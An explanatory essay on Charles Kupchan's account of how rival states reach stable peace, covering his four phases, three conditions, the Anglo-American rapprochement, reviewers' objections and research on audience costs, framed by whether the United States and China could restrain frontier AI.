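# Institutionalized restraint, compatible social orders and shared identity: Charles Kupchan's conditions for great-power peace, and whether the United States and China can restrain frontier AI

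## Concerts, alliances and stable peace: the basic distinctions

Charles Kupchan is an American political scientist who studies how enemies make lasting peace and how great powers can keep order among themselves without a government above them. He is a professor of international affairs at Georgetown University and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

Three of Kupchan's works supply the main ideas. *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* (1991), written with Clifford Kupchan, was one of several works of the time that urged a security system modelled on the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe, according to Humphreys's *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*. *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) compared former enemies across several centuries and traced lasting peace to three conditions: checks on rulers at home, social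 orders that closer ties do not upset, and a sense of cultural kinship. *The New Concert of Powers* (2021), written with Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, proposed a standing global concert of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, with democracies and autocracies on an equal footing. Kupchan has since expanded the proposal to a network of concerts in *Bringing Order to Anarchy* (October 2026), according to the Council's summary, *New CFR Book by Charles A. Kupchan Provides a Guide*.

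### Anarchy, the security dilemma and the balance of power

In international relations, anarchy means that the world has no single government whose laws and courts bind every state. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* argues that war has to remain a possible last resort for a state that believes it has suffered an injustice, because it has nobody to appeal to. Kupchan accepts this starting point from the realists, who explain world politics by power and the search for security. He agrees with them that rivalry is the normal condition of states, but thinks states can escape it.

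Under anarchy, even governments that want nothing from each other can face a security dilemma, in which each spends heavily on defence and both end up less safe. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, have no designs on each other's land. A has a long border and a small army, so it raises ten armoured brigades to defend the border. B's generals can count the brigades but cannot know what A's cabinet intends, and tanks that can stop an invasion can also start one, so B raises twelve. A's cabinet now sees more tanks than B seems to need for defence, concludes that it was right to worry, and orders more of its own.

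Jervis argues in *From Balance to Concert* (1985) that the severity of the security dilemma depends especially on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether striking first gives an advantage. If one state builds bunkers and minefields, its rival has no need to feel threatened. But when the same equipment serves both purposes and striking first brings a large advantage, no state can make itself more secure without threatening another state's security.

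Theorists often model the problem as a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or cheats. Each does best by cheating while the other cooperates, yet both do better by cooperating than by cheating together. In a single round, each player scores higher by cheating. Over many rounds the size of the payoffs matters, and Jervis expects cooperation when cheating gains little over mutual restraint, when being cheated is only slightly worse than open rivalry, and when open rivalry is much worse than restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 9 points a round to each state, open rivalry 1, cheating successfully 10 and being cheated 0. A state that cheats gains one extra point, once. If the victim answers with rivalry from then on, the cheat loses eight points in every later round. If restraint is instead worth 6 and rivalry 5, with the other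 payoffs unchanged, cheating gains four points at once and loses only one in each later round, so a nervous government might well cheat.

The realist Mearsheimer (1994/95), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, gives two reasons to doubt that repeated interaction will sustain military cooperation. First, there may be no later rounds, because a state that wrongly trusts a rival can lose the war before it has a chance to retaliate. Second, a state may refuse a bargain that benefits both sides if the other side would benefit more, since wealth can become military strength. This concern about relative gains would remain even if the problem of cheating were solved.

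Under these conditions, states usually balance. When one of them gathers superior power, others arm or join forces against it, and the result is the balance of power. Kupchan notes that Stephen Walt, another realist, amended this account by arguing that states balance against threats, which they judge by intent as well as capability. Kupchan builds on this idea. If two states could become confident that neither meant the other harm, they would have no reason to balance against each other, however strong either was.

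A balance of power limits violence to some degree. As Jervis describes it, states combine to stop any one of them from dominating, and they treat a defeated enemy leniently because they may want it as an ally later. But each state holds back only because others oppose it, so its restraint ends when that opposition does.

### Alliance, deterrence, collective security and concert

The members of an alliance pool their strength against an outside threat. They may not consider fighting each other while the threat lasts, but Kupchan does not count this as friendship, and he observes that most alliances dissolve long before they become anything deeper. The Atlantic alliance against the Soviet Union is one of his exceptions. Haass and Kupchan concede that an alliance's commitments are more predictable and easier to enforce than a concert's.

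Peace can also rest on deterrence, where each side refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation to do it more harm than the attack could gain. The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight a war against each other from the late 1940s to the early 1990s, a period historians call the "long peace", but both kept war plans ready throughout. Kupchan leaves this case out of his study because deterrence prevented the war and relations between the two stayed hostile. Time alone does not make such a peace friendlier. Brazil and Argentina last fought in the 1820s, and by Kupchan's account they remained suspicious of each other until the 1980s.

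Collective security is a more ambitious idea. In *Collective Security*, Stromberg defines it as a plan for keeping peace through an organization of sovereign states whose members pledge to defend one another against attack. The organization is meant to include most or all states, so the attacker may well be a member, whereas an alliance is directed at an outside enemy. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, and later the United Nations put the idea into practice imperfectly. The term is also used more loosely. Stromberg notes that it has been applied to NATO, and Kupchan at one point uses it for plain mutual defence. Here it is used in the strict sense of joint action against any aggressor, whether or not the aggressor is a member.

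Critics have long complained that collective security locks in existing borders. A promise to resist every attack on those borders suits the states that like them, and Germany between the world wars dismissed the idea as the selfish policy of satisfied powers. The complaint applies at least partly to concerts, which also usually begin from the territorial status quo.

A concert is an arrangement in which the great powers consult regularly, hold back from unilateral gains and settle disputes jointly, while staying sovereign and armed. The name comes from the Concert of Europe, which Britain, Russia, Prussia, Austria and France formed after the defeat of Napoleon. It grew out of an alliance against France. On 20 November 1815, the other four powers bound themselves for twenty years against any new French aggression, and Article 6 of their agreement provided for further meetings of the European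 powers. France was soon included as well. The five undertook to consult one another and to uphold the territorial settlement reached at the Congress of Vienna in 1815. The concert had few formal institutions; the encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe* calls it "as much a state of mind as a formal organization". Lindley counts it as the first multilateral body for managing crises in peacetime.

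In Jervis's account, the members of the Concert did not press every advantage or exploit each other's moments of weakness. States in a balance of power hold back when others would stop them, but members of a concert sometimes hold back even when nobody would, because they expect the same treatment in return and do not want to wreck an arrangement that serves them. That expectation eases the security dilemma, since a government that does not fear others will suddenly seize an advantage has less reason to seize one first. Members still act in their own interest, but they judge that interest over a longer period.

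Unlike collective security, a concert does not oblige every member to go to war when one of them breaks the peace. Haass and Kupchan quote a British memorandum according to which measures of enforcement had been "deliberately left to arise out of the circumstances of the time". Their own design for a modern concert is similarly loose, with no vetoes, formal votes or binding commitments. A member that believed its vital interests were at stake could act alone, but only after exploring the alternatives, and the others would then work out a common response. Haass and Kupchan expect this looseness to attract powers that would refuse a treaty. It also means that no member can be sure in advance what the others will do.

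Concerts are also rare. Jervis finds only three in modern history: 1815 to 1854, 1919 to 1920 and 1945 to 1946. He doubts that the last two really came into being, and he thinks the first was at full strength only until 1822. All three followed a great war against a state that had tried to dominate the rest. They offer little precedent for founding a concert in peacetime, which is a reason to ask what conditions other than the exhaustion and fear of 1815 might produce one.

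### Stable peace and its three depths

Stable peace, as Kupchan uses the term, goes beyond all of these. He defines a zone of stable peace as a group of "strategically proximate states among which war has become unthinkable". Proximity matters because distance alone can keep two countries from fighting. Kupchan notes that war between Paraguay and Mauritius is also unthinkable, but only because they have so little to do with each other. He is interested in states that share a region or strategic theatre and have every opportunity to fight, but no longer consider violence an option.

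Since nobody can observe the unthinkable directly, he lists signs of it:

- The states leave their common borders undefended, or move their forces away from areas they once contested.
- They keep no war plans against each other.
- When one of them raises its defence spending, the other is indifferent or even pleased.
- They set up joint political institutions.
- Their elites, and eventually their publics, come to see war between them as extremely remote.

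The calm reaction to defence spending is perhaps the most telling of these, because it shows that the security dilemma no longer operates between the two states. In a stable peace, A's ten new brigades would not alarm B. The states give up force against each other but may still use it against everyone else.

Kupchan's account of stable peace excludes unions made by conquest and reconciliations that a victor produced by occupying the loser and rebuilding its government, as the United States did in Germany and Japan after 1945. He also distinguishes stable peace from the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies seldom or never fight one another. That finding concerns the absence of war, whereas stable peace requires the rivalry to end. Kupchan maintains that stable peace does not require democracy, that nondemocracies can be reliable partners in keeping the peace, and that Washington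 should judge other states by their conduct abroad.

Stable peace has three degrees. The shallowest is rapprochement, in which former rivals stand down and expect to coexist peacefully. Each keeps its own identity and defines its own interests, but neither regards the other as a danger. Their understandings are mostly tacit. Members of a security community go further and agree, often in a charter or declaration, on rules for handling disputes and for keeping the strong from intimidating the weak. They also develop some sense of being a "we", but each still governs itself and conducts its own policy towards outsiders. In a union, the states merge into one, usually under a constitution, and the old borders lose their strategic importance. Kupchan compares the three to feudal lords who first stop plundering each other, then form a league, and finally combine their lands under a single government.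 He describes four phases on the path into stable peace, from a first concession by one side to a new shared story about who the parties are. Many pairs of states stop well short of union.

Kupchan includes the Concert of Europe among his cases of stable peace, though he admits that it only partly qualifies. Its five members agreed to settle their disputes by negotiation, but some rivalry persisted, and war among them was unlikely but not unthinkable. He keeps it in because states that let down their guard and forgo possible gains are already behaving in a way that anarchy alone would not lead us to expect. The Concert is a useful borderline case because it shows great powers practising considerable restraint before they have become friends.

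### The question for the United States and China

Present relations between Washington and Beijing are not a stable peace. Haass and Kupchan wrote in 2021 that the rivalry was heating up fast and that there was a risk of a military mishap in the Taiwan Strait. But the two governments can restrain their competition without becoming friends. Under limited restraint, rivals agree to limits on one particular matter while they go on planning for war, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with some of their weapons. Concert-like restraint would be more demanding, because the two governments would hold back by habit and joint agreement, across more than one deal, while remaining rivals.

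It is hard to try either on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Kupchan has not worked out how to do so himself. *Between Two Orders*, his 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists managing technological advance among the tasks for which democracies and autocracies will have to tolerate each other's values and forms of government. Yet in Georgetown SFS's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, an interview given before his October 2026 book came out, he counted himself among the many professors who know diplomacy well and have had "scant exposure to AI". His three conditions come from the history of territory, armies and trade, so others have to apply them to AI models and defend doing so. The open question is whether two powers with different governments, economies and identities can hold each other to restraint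 over frontier AI.

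## How enemies become friends in Kupchan's account

Kupchan believes that enemies who make lasting peace follow roughly the same route, whether they are Iroquois tribes in the fifteenth century or South American juntas in the twentieth. In *From International Anarchy to International Society*, the theory chapter of *How Enemies Become Friends*, Kupchan (2010) divides the route into four phases. He calls the sequence an ideal type, which real states follow only approximately.

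### The four phases

In the first phase, unilateral accommodation, a government with more enemies than it can handle offers one of them a concession. It might yield in a border dispute or pull its troops out of contested land. The other side has good reason to suspect a trick. A friendly speech would not reassure it, because a government planning an attack could make the same speech. Kupchan, drawing on the political scientist Andrew Kydd, argues that the first state therefore has to give up something an aggressor would want to keep, which shows that it is probably not an aggressor. If A blows up the fortress from which it could invade B, B has evidence that A does not plan to invade, and the evidence is stronger if the fortress would take years to rebuild. A has also made itself easier to attack, which shows B that A does not expect B to attack.

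Kupchan illustrates the logic with a scene from the film *The Hunt for Red October*. An American submarine is shadowing a Soviet one whose captain may be defecting or may be about to launch missiles. The American commander reverses his propeller, and the noise gives away his position. A hostile commander would be unlikely to do that, so the Soviet captain holds off preparing to fire, and the two begin to communicate. The American had the Soviet boat within range all along, and in Kupchan's cases, too, the stronger side usually concedes first. It can survive a rebuff, and its gesture looks voluntary, whereas the same gesture from a weak state looks like surrender. Even a strong state needs some prior sign that its rival does not seek conquest. If the rival accepts the concession without reciprocating, the rivalry continues.

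If the rival responds with concessions of its own, the two enter a phase of reciprocal restraint. Concessions become routine, and each government stops asking why the other made a particular one and starts to judge its wider aims. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, Kupchan said that governments at this stage often set the hardest disputes aside and return to them once they are more comfortable with each other. They also find ways to make unequal strength less frightening. When Senegal and Gambia formed a confederation in 1982, Senegal gave its small neighbour more seats in the joint parliament than its size warranted. An Iroquois tribe with a grievance that the Grand Council could not resolve would sometimes stay away for a year or two to avoid breaking the consensus. Kupchan argues more broadly that the security dilemma can run in reverse. One state's restraint makes the other safer,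 which allows the other to show some restraint too, and each round makes the next less risky.

In the first two phases, diplomats do nearly all the work, often in secret, because hard-liners at home would call the concessions cowardice. The third phase, societal integration, involves the wider society. Officials meet regularly, firms invest, tourists and students travel, and those who profit lobby for more. The armed forces may support the change, since having one enemy fewer reduces their commitments. Governments now argue for the new friendship in public, so a change of leader is less likely to end it. Kupchan places trade in this phase, after the political settlement, and said in his talk that in many of the cases commerce shrank while peace advanced. Closer contact also harms some groups, and he said that most of the failed cases failed because domestic groups that felt threatened organised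 to stop the process, even where diplomats had found ways to settle their differences.

In the fourth phase, politicians, journalists, teachers and novelists spread new narratives. They play down the old wars and talk of family ties and common values, until the two populations take peace for granted. In Kupchan's account, the feeling between the two sides deepens with each phase, from hope to confidence to trust to solidarity.

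### Where the three conditions come in

Institutionalized restraint, Kupchan's term for checks on rulers at home such as constitutions, parliaments and courts, matters most in the first two phases. A government used to limits on its power is more likely to show restraint abroad, and outsiders can more easily see what it intends. Compatible social orders matter mainly in the third phase, when the two societies mix and each country's elites discover whether closer ties strengthen or threaten them. Cultural commonality, a sense of kinship that rests mainly on ethnicity, race and religion, influences which adversary a hard-pressed government approaches at the start, and later gives politicians and writers material for a story of friendship.

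Of the three conditions, Kupchan calls institutionalized restraint "facilitating" and the other two "necessary". He does insist on strategic restraint, which means that a state withholds power it could use abroad. Checks at home make this more likely, but he finds autocracies that manage it without them. On his theory, two states that have reached stable peace must have practised strategic restraint and had compatible social orders and some cultural kinship, but two states can meet all three of these requirements and remain enemies.

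Whether a condition is necessary or only helpful determines what evidence could prove Kupchan wrong. One clear case of stable peace between states with incompatible social orders would refute his claim that compatibility is necessary. A stable peace between two dictatorships would not weaken his claim that domestic checks on government are helpful, because a critic would have to show that unchecked governments make peace as readily as checked ones. Kupchan uses the terms loosely. Soon after calling compatible social orders necessary, he calls them "permissive", and at one point in the book's first chapter, available as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt*, he calls them only a "key facilitator". If compatibility is necessary, the United States and China cannot reach stable peace while their social orders clash, but if it only helps, they would just find it harder. Neither version of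 the claim applies to restraint that falls short of stable peace.

The conditions can exist for decades without effect, so something has to set the process off. The first trigger is geopolitical necessity, when a government short of means seeks to have fewer enemies. The pressure can also come from inside a country. Brazil's military moderates wanted calm with Argentina partly to weaken the hard-liners in their own security apparatus. A dominant state often anchors the new peace, and it has to be willing to hold back, or its neighbours will band together against it. Finally, a leader has to take the political risk. Kupchan calls such leaders policy entrepreneurs and finds that they often appear after a change of regime or a war. Indonesia gave up its campaign of confrontation against Malaysia only after General Suharto had replaced Sukarno.

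Kupchan argues that peace breaks down through the same sequence in reverse. Hostile stories spread first, then the two societies draw apart, the security dilemma revives, and military rivalry returns. Social and cultural tension therefore comes before strategic tension. He traces the American Civil War to slavery and the clash between a farming and an industrial society, and the split between the Soviet Union and China to ideology. He admits exceptions in the Iroquois, who divided over which side to join in the American Revolutionary War, and the Gulf monarchies, which disagreed over how far to rely on the United States against Iraq and Iran.

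### Britain and the United States, 1895–1906

Kupchan devotes a chapter to the Anglo-American case, which he considers the only peaceful change of leading world power on record. In the mid-1890s Britain faced three rising powers at once, Germany, Japan and the United States, and lacked the means to oppose them all. In 1895 a dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana escalated. Washington invoked the Monroe Doctrine, its claim to keep European powers from interfering in the Americas, and demanded a say. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused. Congress took up the issue and Americans began to talk of war. When the British cabinet asked the Admiralty for advice, the Admiralty answered that it did not have the ships for a war.

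In 1896 Britain accepted arbitration. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, a summary of a presentation by Kupchan, Britain also recognised the Monroe Doctrine for the first time. It wanted only to reduce its commitments in the Americas and was not yet planning a lasting friendship with the United States.

The American government then agreed to arbitrate a quarrel over seal hunting in the Bering Sea, which Kupchan (2010), in *Charles A. Kupchan's "How Enemies Become Friends"*, treats as the first reciprocal concession. When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, Britain was the only European power to support it. History Today's *Theodore Roosevelt and the Special Relationship with Britain* describes British neutrality in that war as verging on friendship; Salisbury had told John Hay in October 1897 that British interests in Cuba were purely commercial. Britain and the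 United States settled the harder questions later. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere Anglo-American relations, 1895-1905* relates that the Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of 1901 secured the American right to build a canal across Central America, which an old treaty with Britain had blocked, and that the two countries settled the boundary between Alaska and Canada in 1903.

At first the British cabinet hid much of this, because it feared an outcry if Parliament and the public learned that the Royal Navy was leaving the western Atlantic. After 1898 it began to seek public support. Businessmen formed an Anglo-American chamber of commerce, new shipping lines opened, and magazines such as the *Atlantic Monthly* and *Scribner's* brought the theme of friendship to more readers. Commentators who had treated the other country as an enemy now called it a cousin. By 1904 people in Britain were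 saying that war with the United States was becoming unthinkable, and the government was abandoning its plans for one. In 1906 the last British regular troops left Canada.

Kupchan finds all three conditions at work. Political reform had strengthened Parliament and weakened the British aristocracy, a stronghold of anti-American feeling. A story of Anglo-Saxon kinship was also available, but it had been for a long time. Haglund (2026), in *The 'Bismarckian Paradox' Explained*, points out that Americans of English descent shared Britain's language and culture throughout the nineteenth century and disliked Britain anyway. Kinship may have been necessary, but it cannot explain why peace came in the 1890s.

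The dates also don't fit the four phases neatly. In 1896, the year of the first concession, Arthur Balfour, then leader of the House of Commons, was using the language of the fourth phase, saying that war with America carried "some of the unnatural horror of a civil war". The canal treaty and the Alaska settlement belong to the second phase but came after the public campaign had begun. Myers argues in *Dissolving Tensions* that the rapprochement began before the American Civil War and that the Treaty of Washington of 1871 was central to it. If Myers is right, the Venezuelan concession came late in the rapprochement and did not start it.

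Britain also gave far more than it got. *IV. Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* argues that the United States won a complete diplomatic victory in the disputes over Venezuela, the canal and Alaska because it had the power and the strategic advantage. On that reading, Britain gave way to a country it could no longer resist in the Americas, then adapted to the loss. Kupchan's second phase requires an exchange, but an arbitration over seals seems a small return for Britain's defeats in all three disputes.

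Some rivalry continued after Britain and the United States became friends. War on the Rocks' *A Tale of Two Hegemons* reports that by 1922 American power worried the British government more than Japanese power did, and that the basic purpose of the Washington naval treaties was to prevent competition between Britain and the United States. Yet Kupchan counts a calm reaction to the other side's military spending as a sign of stable peace. He does place the case at the shallowest level, rapprochement, and suggests that the two countries could not imagine a security community until the Atlantic Charter of 1941. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals can step back from war and stay back, but weaker evidence that they do so in four distinct steps.

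### The twenty cases

The book covers twenty cases, of which twelve are successes and eight are failures.

| Depth of peace | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rapprochement | Britain and the United States, 1895–1906; Norway and Sweden, 1905–35; Argentina and Brazil, 1979–98 | Britain and Japan, 1902–23; China and the Soviet Union, 1949–60 |
| Security community | Concert of Europe, 1815–48; European Community, 1949–63; Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), from 1967 | Concert of Europe, 1848–53; Gulf Cooperation Council, from 1981 |
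| Union | Swiss Confederation, 1291–1848; Iroquois Confederation, 1450–1777; United Arab Emirates, from 1971; United States, 1789; Italy, 1861; Germany, 1871 | United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria), 1958–61; Senegambian Confederation, 1982–89; American Civil War, 1861; Singapore's expulsion from Malaysia, 1965 |

Kupchan chose cases that vary in outcome, regime, social order, culture, region and period, and he preferred many short studies to a few deep ones. Only the Anglo-American case has its own chapter, and he concedes in the Council on Foreign Relations excerpt that it may have too much influence on the theory. He gives only a cursory look to five of the unions: the founding of the United States, of Italy and of Germany, the American Civil War, and the break between Malaysia and Singapore.

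The sample covers only eighteen separate groupings, because the Concert and the United States each appear twice, once as a success and once as a failure. Kupchan also had some freedom in deciding what to call a success. Switzerland counts as one success despite five civil wars between 1291 and 1848, while the United States, which had one civil war, counts as a success followed by a failure.

Kupchan studies how states become friends by consent, so he excludes conquest, occupation and short-lived alliances. These exclusions are hard to apply in practice. He does not treat the reconciliation of France and Germany as a separate case, but has to discuss it in the chapter on the European Community. He includes German unification despite the wars around it, arguing that most of the fighting was against outsiders and that the German states generally negotiated the final merger.

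### Gunitsky's and Goddard's objections

*Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012) contains three political scientists' reviews of the book and Kupchan's response. Seva Gunitsky, the most hostile of the three, complained that Kupchan compares peace that lasted with peace that collapsed but never looks at cases in which peace failed to start. He asked how many concessions had led to war.

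This is a serious problem. Suppose governments made sixty costly concessions over a century, and fifteen led to peace while forty-five brought only further demands or war. A scholar who studied only the fifteen would find a concession at the start of each and might well recommend concessions, even though three in four had failed. Kupchan's eight failures do not solve this problem, because in all of them the parties had already built some kind of partnership before it collapsed. These cases can help explain why some partnerships last, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a government's first offer is to work.

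Kupchan's response does not address the point. He allows in principle that offers may be rejected, and he advises a state to make one only when it has some reason to think its rival is not predatory. But leaders have to make that judgment, and they may be wrong. At the Wilson Center launch, the political scientist Martha Finnamore asked how leaders are supposed to know when conciliation has become a strategic necessity. Nicholson, a retired American diplomat who found the book persuasive, thought the conditions it requires might be the exception in much of today's world, but nobody can say how rare success is without a count of failed offers.

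Gunitsky also found a contradiction in the first phase. The state that moves first is supposed to be in peril, or it would have no need to concede, but also powerful, or its concession would look like desperation. He allowed that a state might briefly be both, before its rivals noticed its weakness. Kupchan did not reply to this either, but his theory avoids the contradiction, because a state can be stronger than the rival it approaches and still too weak to face all its rivals together.

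The description fits his main case less clearly. Britain had the world's largest empire, but it was the weaker party in the Americas, and the Admiralty knew it. American leaders could reasonably have seen Britain's concession of 1896 as a retreat. They reciprocated anyway, so a concession may not have to look voluntary to succeed, and Kupchan's requirements for the first phase may be too strict.

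Gunitsky's third complaint is that the successful security communities do not fit the model. He argues that the Concert lacked both necessary conditions, attributes the European Community largely to American money and pressure, and doubts that ASEAN is a security community, given the border clashes between Thailand and Cambodia. He also says that none of the three began with a unilateral concession.

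Kupchan did respond here, but mainly by noting that Gunitsky had disputed only three of twenty cases and had spent four paragraphs on them. That defence would carry some weight if the theory described only tendencies, but Kupchan calls his conditions necessary, so a single sound counterexample is enough to refute them. The three cases are also the only successful security communities in the book. Gunitsky overstates his argument too, since Kupchan treats Indonesia's decision to back down in its confrontation with Malaysia as the step that made ASEAN possible.

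Stacie Goddard criticized the theory itself for drawing on so many causes, including strategic need, domestic politics, social structure and identity, that she found it hard to imagine a case that would not fit. "Strategic necessity" seemed to her to cover almost anything that makes a state want peace, from imperial overstretch in Britain to domestic uncertainty in Southeast Asia. She also thought the weight of each cause shifted from case to case. Strategy seems to explain nearly all of the peace between Britain and the United States, where she doubted that talk of Anglo-Saxon kinship had much effect, while race is decisive between Britain and Japan. Kupchan does not test the Japanese case against the simpler explanation that Britain dropped Japan to please the Americans. Goddard was also not convinced that German unification is just a deeper version of the peace between Argentina and Brazil,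 and she noted that many historians stress Prussian coercion. If they are right, Germany belongs among the cases Kupchan excludes.

Greg Anderson, the third reviewer, added that the book seldom shows whether leaders understood their own gestures as Kupchan does. Like Gunitsky, he thought Kupchan had neglected the American presence in Western Europe after 1945, which may have made it far safer for France to accommodate Germany.

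Kupchan conceded that the theory is less economical than one might like, that strategic necessity takes different forms, that he could have said more about the coalitions behind risky concessions, and that he had not fully explained why some states move beyond rapprochement to deeper kinds of peace. He defended the number of causes by saying that he had started from a problem rather than a theory and needed several theories to stay true to the facts. He defended the range of cases by pointing to the striking similarity he had found among them across time, space and culture.

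These replies address the complaint that the theory is untidy, but not Goddard's worry that it cannot be proved wrong. Her worry is somewhat exaggerated, because a stable peace between culturally distant peoples would count against Kupchan's claim of necessity. But he also holds that peoples can come to see themselves as kin through reconciliation, so a scholar who already knows that peace succeeded may find kinship that nobody would have noticed beforehand. A fair test would have one group of researchers rate the social orders and cultural ties of many rival pairs as they stood at the start, without knowing the outcomes, and would include pairs whose first concessions did not lead to peace. Kupchan did not attempt this. He wrote in the first chapter that he was offering scholars a framework and policy makers a guide, not testing a determinate model. His evidence supports that description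 better than it supports his claim that the conditions are necessary.

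## Institutionalized restraint: do checks at home produce restraint abroad?

Institutionalized restraint concerns how a country governs itself, while strategic restraint concerns how it treats other states. A ruler is under institutionalized restraint when a parliament can refuse him money or a court can overrule him, and he usually obeys. He practises strategic restraint when he has the troops to occupy a disputed valley but chooses not to. Either can exist without the other. Kupchan gives Greece and Turkey as an example of democracies that have not made stable peace.

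A government can be under real checks without being democratic. A king who needs the consent of a parliament of landowners to raise taxes is constrained even if few of his subjects can vote. Kupchan thinks such a king has much of what a peacemaker needs, because what matters to Kupchan is "the willingness of governments to control themselves", not popular control. But the phrase blurs his own distinction. Courts and parliaments matter because they can stop a ruler who is unwilling to restrain himself. A rival who has to rely on the ruler's willingness must still guess at his intentions.

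### Four reasons a rival might feel safer

Kupchan identifies four features of liberal democracies that should reassure a rival. Other constitutional governments have these features to a lesser degree.

Checks at home restrain a state abroad most directly through the institutions that impose them. Suppose country A's president needs the legislature's approval to pay for a war. A's rival, B, can see that an attack would require many people to agree, including some who would gain by showing that the president's reasons were weak. The legislature could also use its power to block concessions to B, however. Kupchan also argues that leaders used to following rules at home will want rules abroad, but this is less convincing, since British ministers answered to Parliament throughout the conquest of a large empire.

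Transparency works differently, because it lets B see what A wants, not just what A can do. B's diplomats can read A's budget debates, follow its elections and polls, and compare what ministers say in public with what their critics say about them. A would find it hard to keep a plan of conquest out of all these sources. Kupchan quotes Andrew Kydd's view that if a democracy only wants security, its open politics will reveal this. But open politics would reveal hostility just as clearly, so transparency reassures B only when A's intentions are peaceful.

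Checks at home can also make a state's commitments more credible. An elected leader who breaks a public promise may face audience costs, meaning that voters punish the breach. Other states can see that the leader made the promise publicly and that an opposition party is ready to exploit any failure to keep it. Kupchan thinks this matters most between unequal partners, since a small state that lowers its guard needs some assurance that the large one will not take it over.

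Kupchan's last feature is policy adaptability. A leader who makes concessions to an enemy has to persuade his country that he is taking an opportunity and not giving in. Kupchan believes elected leaders find this easier. They depend less on foreign confrontation to justify their rule, they can recruit firms and other groups that would profit from peace, and open debate makes it unlikely that any single entrenched interest can veto the policy. B therefore sees a government that can survive making a concession.

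Credibility and adaptability conflict. B trusts A's promise because A's leaders would find it hard to change course, but they could make the promise only because changing course had been easy. Kupchan might answer that a democracy adjusts before it commits itself and holds firm afterwards. But the elections and open debate that let it adjust continue after the commitment.

Kupchan expects institutionalized restraint to matter most in the first two phases of peacemaking, but diplomats often conduct these phases in secret, which weakens two of the four mechanisms, transparency and audience costs. Voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard about, and a rival learns little from a parliamentary debate if ministers are hiding the policy from parliament, as the British cabinet did in the Anglo-American case.

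Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, challenges the claim about adaptability. To end a rivalry, a leader must be willing to make peace and able to win support for it at home. Voters know less about the rival than the leader does, so they judge his advice partly by his reputation. If a hawk recommends peace, they conclude that the case for it must be strong. They learn little from a dove's recommendation, because he would have made it anyway. Doves therefore struggle to win voters' support for peace, and the hawks who could win it seldom want peace. An autocratic dove does not need voters' support. On this theory, peace is most likely when a democratic hawk faces an autocratic dove.

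Goldfien finds this pairing in both of his cases, Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. The cases differ in geography, the balance of power and whether territory was at stake, so it is less likely that any one of those factors explains both outcomes. But he chose two successes, so they cannot show how often a dovish autocrat tries and fails. He also sets a lower standard than Kupchan, counting a cold peace with normal working relations as a rapprochement. Even so, his theory covers the opening of a reconciliation, the stage at which Kupchan expects governments with domestic checks to do best. Goldfien gives good reason to think that voters are an obstacle for a leader who already wants peace.

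### Constitutional monarchies, a tribal council and the outliers

Kupchan's non-democratic examples of institutionalized restraint are Prussia, Piedmont and the Iroquois Confederation. Prussia and Piedmont adopted constitutions after the revolutions of 1848 and later led the unification of Germany and Italy. He argues that constitutional rule helped persuade their weaker neighbours that they would be joining a merger rather than submitting to a conquest. Each Iroquois tribe governed itself by consensus, without a written constitution of this kind, and the tribes built the same custom into the institutions of their union.

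The Iroquois fit the theory best, because their practices at home and between the tribes were visibly alike. Prussia fits it badly. From 1862 Otto von Bismarck governed for four years without a budget approved by parliament, and in 1866 Prussia annexed Hanover, which had sided with Austria against it. The Prussian constitution restrained the government less than a neighbour might have assumed. This supports Stacie Goddard's doubt that German unification was consensual.

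Kupchan also lists governments that showed restraint abroad without institutional checks at home, including the three absolutist members of the Concert of Europe, the Soviet Union and China in the 1950s, Indonesia in 1966 and Brazil in 1979. He explains their restraint by strategic need or by an advantage their rulers expected at home. These exceptions make up a large share of a sample of twenty cases. Even his claim that checks at home are merely helpful therefore needs evidence that governments with such checks do better on average, and Kupchan does not calculate whether they do.

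In the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, Greg Anderson complained that the condition needed to be specified further, since restraint "evidently comes in all shapes and sizes". He wanted research on where restraint comes from, particularly in undemocratic states. His complaint is fair, and specifying the condition matters more once dictators' colleagues count as a check.

### Audience costs without voters

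The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that a leader can face audience costs in a country without elections if three conditions hold. Some group at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader. The group must think it is worse to make a commitment and drop it than never to make it. And foreigners must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

A politburo or a junta can meet all three requirements. Plotters move against a dictator only if each expects the others to join, which is less likely when he controls the secret police and the top appointments. Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB, and in 1964 his colleagues removed him and nearly all kept their posts. Members of Argentina's junta ousted three of its leaders between 1976 and 1983. Saddam Hussein used his intelligence services to find opponents and filled high offices with relatives, who would have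 had much to lose if he fell. Weeks calls regimes like Saddam's personalist and expects their commitments to have little credibility.

She tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. Her measure was whether the target of a threat or a use of force responded with military action of its own. If a target believes that the challenger means what it says, it should be more inclined to let the challenge pass. After allowing for power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, Weeks estimated these chances of a military response:

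| Challenger | Estimated chance that the target responds with force |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy (under three years old) | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

The estimate for military regimes was too imprecise to distinguish them from democracies. The gap between personalist and single-party regimes was much clearer, which suggests that how much a dictator answers to his colleagues matters more than whether the country is a democracy.

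These figures concern threats, but peace depends on promises. Weeks argues that the same logic applies to promises, because a leader can also be punished for breaking a promise not to invade. That is plausible, but her test does not show it. Audience costs may even prolong a rivalry. If a junta punishes its leader for backing down, a leader who has publicly claimed an island cannot easily give it up, even if his promises would be credible once he did.

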